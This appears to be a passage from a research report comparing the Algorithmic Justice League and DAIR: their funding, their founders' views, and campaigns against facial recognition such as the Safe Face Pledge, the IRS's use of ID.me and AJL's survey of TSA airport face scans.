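DAIR began with money from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. MacArthur later gave it $800,000 over 22 months, according to the foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. AJL's documented funders include Heising-Simons, which gave $400,000, and the Rockefeller Foundation, which profiles AJL among its grantees. These records show no shared funder, but they are not complete lists of donors.

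The Heising-Simons grant gave AJL "flexible support", and the MacArthur grant covered DAIR's general operating costs. Such funding lets an organisation choose its own work, which matters to groups that criticise powerful companies. It also gives the funder little reason to require joint projects.

The launch notice, the grant records and AJL's press page mention no joint study, event or campaign by AJL and DAIR, and no one holding posts at both. Small collaborations could be missing from these sources, but a major joint programme would probably appear in at least one of them. DAIR has a clearer staff connection to Google through Alex Hanna, who sent the Ethical AI team's demands to management and later became DAIR's director of research.

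The founders have more in common than their organisations do. The Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, lists both Buolamwini and Gebru in the network of its Just Tech programme. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, they and Raji signed a letter in 2019 supporting the Brooklyn tenants who opposed facial recognition in their buildings. This was advocacy by individuals, more than two years before Gebru founded DAIR.

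### Different ways of working

AJL and DAIR both want people harmed by AI to have more say over it, but they go about it differently. AJL tries to change public opinion and policy. In Code for Science and Society's announcement, Buolamwini says she also wants to connect the "excoded", her term for people who have been harmed, with organisations that can support them. AJL's research includes a report on paying outsiders to find algorithmic harms, much as software companies pay people to find security flaws.

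DAIR is mainly a research institute. MacArthur divides its work into three areas: producing data that marginalised groups can use to argue for change, developing ways to do research without exploiting the people involved, and imagining alternative technologies. Sefala's project belongs to the first area. She used computer vision to investigate a social problem, whereas an audit of face software measures the errors in a company's product.

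Gebru and Denton (2024), in *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, explain why an audit of errors is not enough. Remi Denton works at Google Research and was another of the authors of *Saving Face*. They argue that measuring fairness helps with only "a narrow segment" of the harms from software that interprets images, and adopt a classification with five types:

- Representational harms affect how a system portrays people, as when it reproduces a stereotype.
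- Allocative harms deprive people of opportunities or resources.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some people than for others.
- Interpersonal harms arise when technology damages relations between people, for instance when someone uses a faked sexual video to silence a journalist.
- Social system harms affect whole institutions or societies, for example by widening inequality.

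The error gaps in Gender Shades fit most directly under quality of service. Many of the other harms have no purely technical remedy, so Gebru and Denton tell researchers they can refuse to build some systems. They also recommend small tools for specific tasks, developed with the communities that will use them. One of their examples is a mobile app that helps farmers monitor their plants' health.

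This overlaps with AJL's position, since AJL also opposes some uses of face software, however accurate it is. The two differ partly in audience. A moratorium depends on persuading governments or companies to stop using or selling a product, while refusal depends on persuading researchers not to create it. Refusal can work earlier, but a company may find someone else willing to do the job.

### Company money

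Gebru designed DAIR to be independent of large technology companies, and her book with Denton includes a section on finding funding outside the military and multinational corporations. She has also worried about depending on foundations. She told Communications of the ACM that DAIR wanted its own revenue so that it would not start "catering to a specific group of funders". DAIR was considering what services it might sell, possibly including algorithmic audits, but had no firm plans.

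AJL has been more willing than DAIR to work with a company, as its audit for the skincare brand Olay shows, but the contrast is easy to overstate. Denton's job at Google did not prevent a book that criticises corporate influence, and selling audits would give DAIR some of the conflicts of interest that any paid auditor faces. Before starting work, an auditor can reduce these conflicts by securing the right to publish its findings.

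### Claims of existential risk

Neither founder regards a takeover by superintelligent AI as the main danger. Before she founded DAIR, Gebru wrote that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. According to a 2025 profile by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, she believes profit and military demand drive the push for AI. In her 2026 Democracy Now! interview, she accused technology executives of trying to avoid oversight.

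In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini wrote that she did not believe AI systems by themselves posed an existential risk as superintelligent agents. She also opposed putting AI in weapons, and pointed out that a false police match or a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian can lead to a death without superintelligence.

Both are right that present harms need attention whatever happens later. Gebru's suspicion of executives is a good reason not to let them write their own rules, but it doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because people with selfish motives can still be right about a risk. The two concerns also don't always compete, since independent testing and legal protection for employees who speak out, which Gebru called for after leaving Google, would help expose biased products as well as dangerous ones.

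## How does AJL work with AI Now, Data & Society and civil-rights groups?

AJL's closest partners have been campaigners and lawyers. It has run campaigns with the digital rights group Fight for the Future, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the privacy centre at Georgetown Law. Its link to AI Now is mainly through Raji, who has worked with both. Its only link to Data & Society seems to be shared aims.

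### Two research institutes

Raji worked with Buolamwini on the Amazon audit and was later a fellow at AI Now. AJL also lists her among the researchers who led its report on rewarding people who find algorithmic harms. A researcher who works with two groups can bring methods and contacts from one to the other, but that doesn't commit either group to the other's projects.

In June 2019, Buolamwini of AJL and Whittaker of AI Now also both testified at a House science committee hearing on the social effects of AI. The committee chose the witnesses, so the hearing is not evidence of a joint campaign.

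The Algorithmic Justice League's policy and advocacy page lists letters, hearings and campaigns, but names neither AI Now nor Data & Society as a partner in any of them. The brief entries omit most signatories, so either institute may have signed some of the same letters. AJL's online library includes outside work, such as a brief on race and surveillance from a Stanford centre, but no report by Data & Society. AJL and Data & Society both want the public to understand how automated systems affect inequality, and they may well read each other's work, but that doesn't amount to any of the five kinds of tie.

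### The Safe Face Pledge

AJL and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology launched the Safe Face Pledge on 11 December 2018. A company that signed would promise not to contribute to uses of face software that risk human life, and not to help governments conduct secret or discriminatory surveillance. The company would also test its products for bias, let outsiders examine them, and change its legal documents to match the pledge.

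The Safe Face Pledge (2018) campaign used its launch notice to urge eight organisations to sign, including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google. Three smaller companies, Yoti, Simprints and Robbie.AI, had already agreed. They are the only companies on the list of signatories still shown on the pledge's website. AJL and Georgetown closed the project in February 2021 and gave no reason on the website.

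Low uptake is a plausible explanation. Companies that sold to police had the most to lose by signing, and by 2021 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had each announced their own limits. Ryan Calo, a law professor on AI Now's board, had doubted the approach from the start. In Stanford CIS's *Privacy groups urge tech firms to sign Safe Face Pledge*, he argued that if some companies refused to sell the software, others would step in, and that campaigners should focus more on the law. Too few companies signed to test his prediction, but a law binds even companies that would never volunteer. Buolamwini had already called for federal regulation herself, and she described the pledge as "a start".

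The pledge drew public support from groups including Data for Black Lives, the racial equity institute PolicyLink, and the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for warning about existential risk from AI.

### Tenants, schools and a letter to Congress

AJL signed the 2019 letter to New York's housing agency supporting the Brooklyn tenants. Their landlord needed the agency's approval for the plan because the buildings were rent-stabilised. The tenants led the campaign and had their own lawyers, while AJL lent its expertise. The landlord dropped the plan that November, after months of organising and press coverage, so it is hard to say how much the letter mattered. The agency therefore never made a ruling that would have guided other landlords.

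AJL also supported a bill to keep biometric surveillance out of New York schools. The state adopted a moratorium in 2020, and its education department banned facial recognition in schools in 2023.

A national effort achieved less. AJL joined more than 35 organisations in a letter asking Congress to suspend the use of facial recognition. The letter was entered into the record of a House Homeland Security Committee hearing, but Congress did not order a suspension. The Department of Homeland Security later installed face scanners at hundreds of airports.

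### The tax agency and ID.me

AJL's quickest success came in 2022 against the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The IRS planned to make people verify their identity through a private company, ID.me, before they could use their online accounts to see their tax records. They would photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and software would compare the two. People could still file a tax return without doing this.

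In January ID.me admitted that it also compared selfies with a larger collection of faces to detect fraud, which it had previously denied. That month AJL, Fight for the Future and EPIC launched a petition, DumpID.me, demanding that the IRS stop using the company's service. They also wrote to legislators, and Buolamwini made the case in The Atlantic. Members of Congress from both parties objected too.

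On 7 February the IRS said it would "transition away from using a third-party service for facial recognition". Later that month it began letting people verify their identity through a live video interview instead of a face scan. In March the campaigners extended their demand to every government agency that used ID.me.

The campaigners had won taxpayers a choice about whether to use the selfie, but the IRS kept ID.me as a way to sign in. AJL started another campaign, No Case/No Face, to hold the agency to its promise. It also promoted an article warning that anyone who used ID.me gave up the right to join a class action against the company.

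The campaign probably moved faster than the pledge because it needed only one agency to change a policy that had not fully taken effect. It also helped that the dispute broke out at the start of tax season. So many people objected at once that nobody can say how much AJL and its partners contributed to the result.

### Tawana Petty and Data for Black Lives

Data for Black Lives is a group of activists, organisers and mathematicians who use data science to improve Black people's lives. Its co-founder Lucas Mason-Brown endorsed the Safe Face Pledge, and AJL spoke on the opening panel of the group's second conference.

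Tawana Petty, an organiser from Detroit, is the main personal link. Science Friday's *Seeking Algorithmic Justice In Policing AI* describes her opposition to Project Green Light, in which Detroit businesses pay to install cameras that send live footage to a police crime centre. She later worked as an organiser for Data for Black Lives, and by April 2023 she was AJL's director of policy and advocacy. She held the two jobs one after the other, so her career shows that AJL recruited from the wider movement, not that the organisations shared staff.

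Petty's experience was directly relevant to AJL's work. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters after a false match, and AJL later gave him its first Gender Shades Justice Award. Petty also supervised the interns who helped collect data for AJL's study of airport face scans, its largest recent project.

### Testimony

Buolamwini has spoken for AJL before the Federal Trade Commission and two House committees, according to AJL's *Policy Makers Briefings*. She presented Gender Shades as evidence at the House Oversight hearing in May 2019. Clare Garvie of Georgetown and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) testified alongside her on the law and police use of facial recognition.

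In *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, written testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights, Buolamwini (2024) argued that the law should cover all software that extracts data from faces. Otherwise, she warned, police could avoid limits on facial recognition by searching camera footage for people with a certain skin tone or type of facial hair. This is a good legal reason for AJL to use the term "facial recognition" broadly, even though doing so can confuse readers of an audit.

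She also asked agencies to publish error rates for each demographic group. The top-listed algorithm on a NIST leaderboard was, in the worst case, more than 3,000 times as likely to produce a false match for West African women aged 65 and over as for Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. The ratio is so large partly because false matches were extremely rare for the men, but the women's rate was still 15 times the average. Some algorithms lower on the list did much better for these women, so an agency that chose by overall rank could have picked a worse product for them.

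But accuracy was only part of her case. She described a tenant with vision loss who was nearly evicted because cameras in her subsidised housing seemed to show her lending her entry fob to someone else, who was in fact a friend bringing her groceries. Correctly identifying everyone in the footage would not have prevented the problem.

### How AJL studied airport face scans

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs US airport checkpoints, where cameras compare travellers' faces with the photos on their identity documents. The agency says travellers can refuse. In 2023, AJL began asking travellers whether they knew they could refuse and what happened when they tried.

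Travellers answered through an online "scorecard", which AJL shared on its website, social media and in newsletters. Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) report in *Comply to Fly?* that 864 responses had arrived by 2 June 2025. They based their main results on 420 of these, which covered 91 airports and were about flights since March 2024, when the TSA considered the programme fully operational. They left out border checks and airline boarding gates, and sorted written comments into categories by hand.

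Buolamwini had given the Commission on Civil Rights some early results, which can be compared with those in the final study.

| What respondents reported | Early results, March 2024 | Flights from March 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No clear information about the programme | Over 90% | 74% |
| No sign about opting out | Over 85% | 55.5% |
| No spoken notice of the right to opt out | Over 95% | 99% |

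Signs seem to have improved, though different people answered in each period. Spoken notice did not improve, and only four of the 420 respondents said an officer had asked for their consent. The TSA's 2020 privacy assessment relied on signs and public information to tell travellers about their options, so an officer who said nothing was not necessarily breaking the agency's rules. But signs are a poor substitute for spoken notice if more than half of the respondents missed them.

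The study also asked who had tried to refuse. Of the 411 people who gave a clear answer, 237 had asked to opt out, and 195 of them succeeded. The other 174 had not asked, for these reasons:

- 83 did not know they could.
- 48 had their faces scanned before they had a chance to ask.
- 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences.
- 8 simply said they had not asked.

Some officers gave false information, for example that the scan was mandatory. Of the 192 people who described how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment. One officer called a traveller stupid for declining, but a traveller in Las Vegas found opting out "simple and easy".

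### What a self-selected sample can show

The study cannot show what share of all travellers officers mistreat. Its respondents chose to take part, and many probably followed AJL already. AJL had been telling people about their right to refuse, which probably explains why more than half of the respondents used it. People with a bad experience also had more reason to fill in the form. On AJL's *TSA Scorecard* itself, respondents could read about a 2019 theft of travellers' photographs and AJL's doubts about whether people would learn that they could opt out.

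The finding about spoken notice is more reliable. Officers had told only four of the 420 respondents about their right to refuse. If officers had told half of all travellers, those they hadn't told would have to have been about 100 times as likely to respond as those they had. Such a large difference is hard to believe, so officers probably told few travellers, though the true share could still be several times higher than 1%.

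Others repeated AJL's figures less carefully. Fight for the Future's *Bombshell airport facial recognition report today* (2025) said that 80% of those surveyed were concerned about the collection of face data. The figure appears to come from a table that counts only the 365 people who raised concerns. As a share of all 420 respondents, it would be about 70%. According to Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025), Buolamwini said that 74% did not know they could opt out. In the study, 74% is the share who received no clear information, and many of them must have known they could opt out, because most respondents asked to do so.

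### What happened after the study

AJL called for a halt to the TSA's face scans while the public debated them. The agency maintains that travellers can decline without losing their place in line.

AJL released the study on 29 July 2025, a day before a Senate committee was due to consider the Traveler Privacy Protection Act. The bipartisan bill would make an ordinary identity check the default unless a traveller chose a face scan. Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's 'facial recognition experiment'* reports that airlines and two trade groups opposed the bill, with the trade groups saying any traveller could "easily opt-out". The committee dropped the bill from its schedule at the last minute, and its chair, Ted Cruz, said it was not ready.

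The TSA has continued to expand its use of facial recognition, with a January 2026 plan to take its Touchless ID programme from 15 airports to 65 (Aviation Week, *TSA Expanding Touchless Facial Recognition To 65 Airports*). Passengers have to opt in, as AJL wanted for any face scan, but Touchless ID compares each face with the photographs of everyone due to travel that day. AJL considers this riskier than checking one face against one document, because false matches become more likely as the number of photographs grows.

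In September the agency added new biometric gates (Liang 2026, *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*). That month members of Congress also revived a broader moratorium bill, which would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress to use biometric systems (Kimery 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). In October the Homeland Security inspector general found that the TSA was not properly protecting passengers' face data (Cope and Ladun 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*). Travellers could still refuse the scan in late November (Miller 2026, *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*). AJL has helped publicise that right but has not won the halt.

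### The Olay audit

In 2021 AJL also worked with a company that invited scrutiny, the skincare brand Olay. Together with ORCAA, the auditing firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, they tested Olay's Skin Advisor, which analyses selfies. ORCAA had supported the Safe Face Pledge.

The audit found that the tool was more accurate for people with lighter skin and for people aged 30 to 39. Olay took steps to reduce the bias and paid for 1,000 girls to attend a coding camp run by Black Girls Code.

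AJL chose Olay partly because the company was willing to get people's consent before using their selfies, which avoided the problem with IBM's Flickr dataset. Cooperation can also give auditors better access to a system than outsiders get. But the company gains good publicity from an audit it has agreed to, and Olay made this one part of an advertising campaign called Decode the Bias. The unfavourable findings make the audit more credible, but a skincare company risks much less by admitting bias than a company selling face software to police does. AJL's success with Olay is therefore weak evidence that cooperation would have worked with Amazon.

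### AJL's part in recent coalitions

AJL's recent alliances have been fairly loose. Before the 2025 Super Bowl, it repeated a call, supported by other groups, for the National Football League to stop using facial recognition in stadiums. Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, spoke at AJL's 2024 summit on airport scans, and the group promoted AJL's airport study on the day it came out. Fight for the Future's *Stop the Spread of Facial Recognition at Airports* used the 99% figure to argue for the Senate bill. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI helped distribute the airport study.

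But EPIC (2025) did not name AJL as a signer of a letter supporting the bill that July. It named itself, the ACLU, Fight for the Future and the Project on Government Oversight. AJL is also absent from *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a major essay collection published in September 2026 by the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition. The essays cover hiring, disability, housing, immigration enforcement and voting. Neither absence suggests a dispute. AJL seems to supply evidence to other groups more often than it joins their formal coalitions.

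That evidence is AJL's most distinctive contribution. Legal groups can bring lawsuits and draft bills, and policy institutes can propose rules, but few can both test face software and gather accounts from the people it affects. AJL also uses films and poetry to reach people who would never read an audit. A federal privacy board identified only 97 traveller complaints to the TSA about facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. The agency's complaint system had no category for the technology. AJL's scorecard gave travellers another way to report problems, and The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* describes a legal argument that draws on their accounts.

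Other groups rely on AJL's figures, so better sampling would help them too. AJL could ask randomly chosen passengers at a few airports whether an officer had told them they could refuse. The TSA and the airlines would find the resulting figure harder to dismiss.
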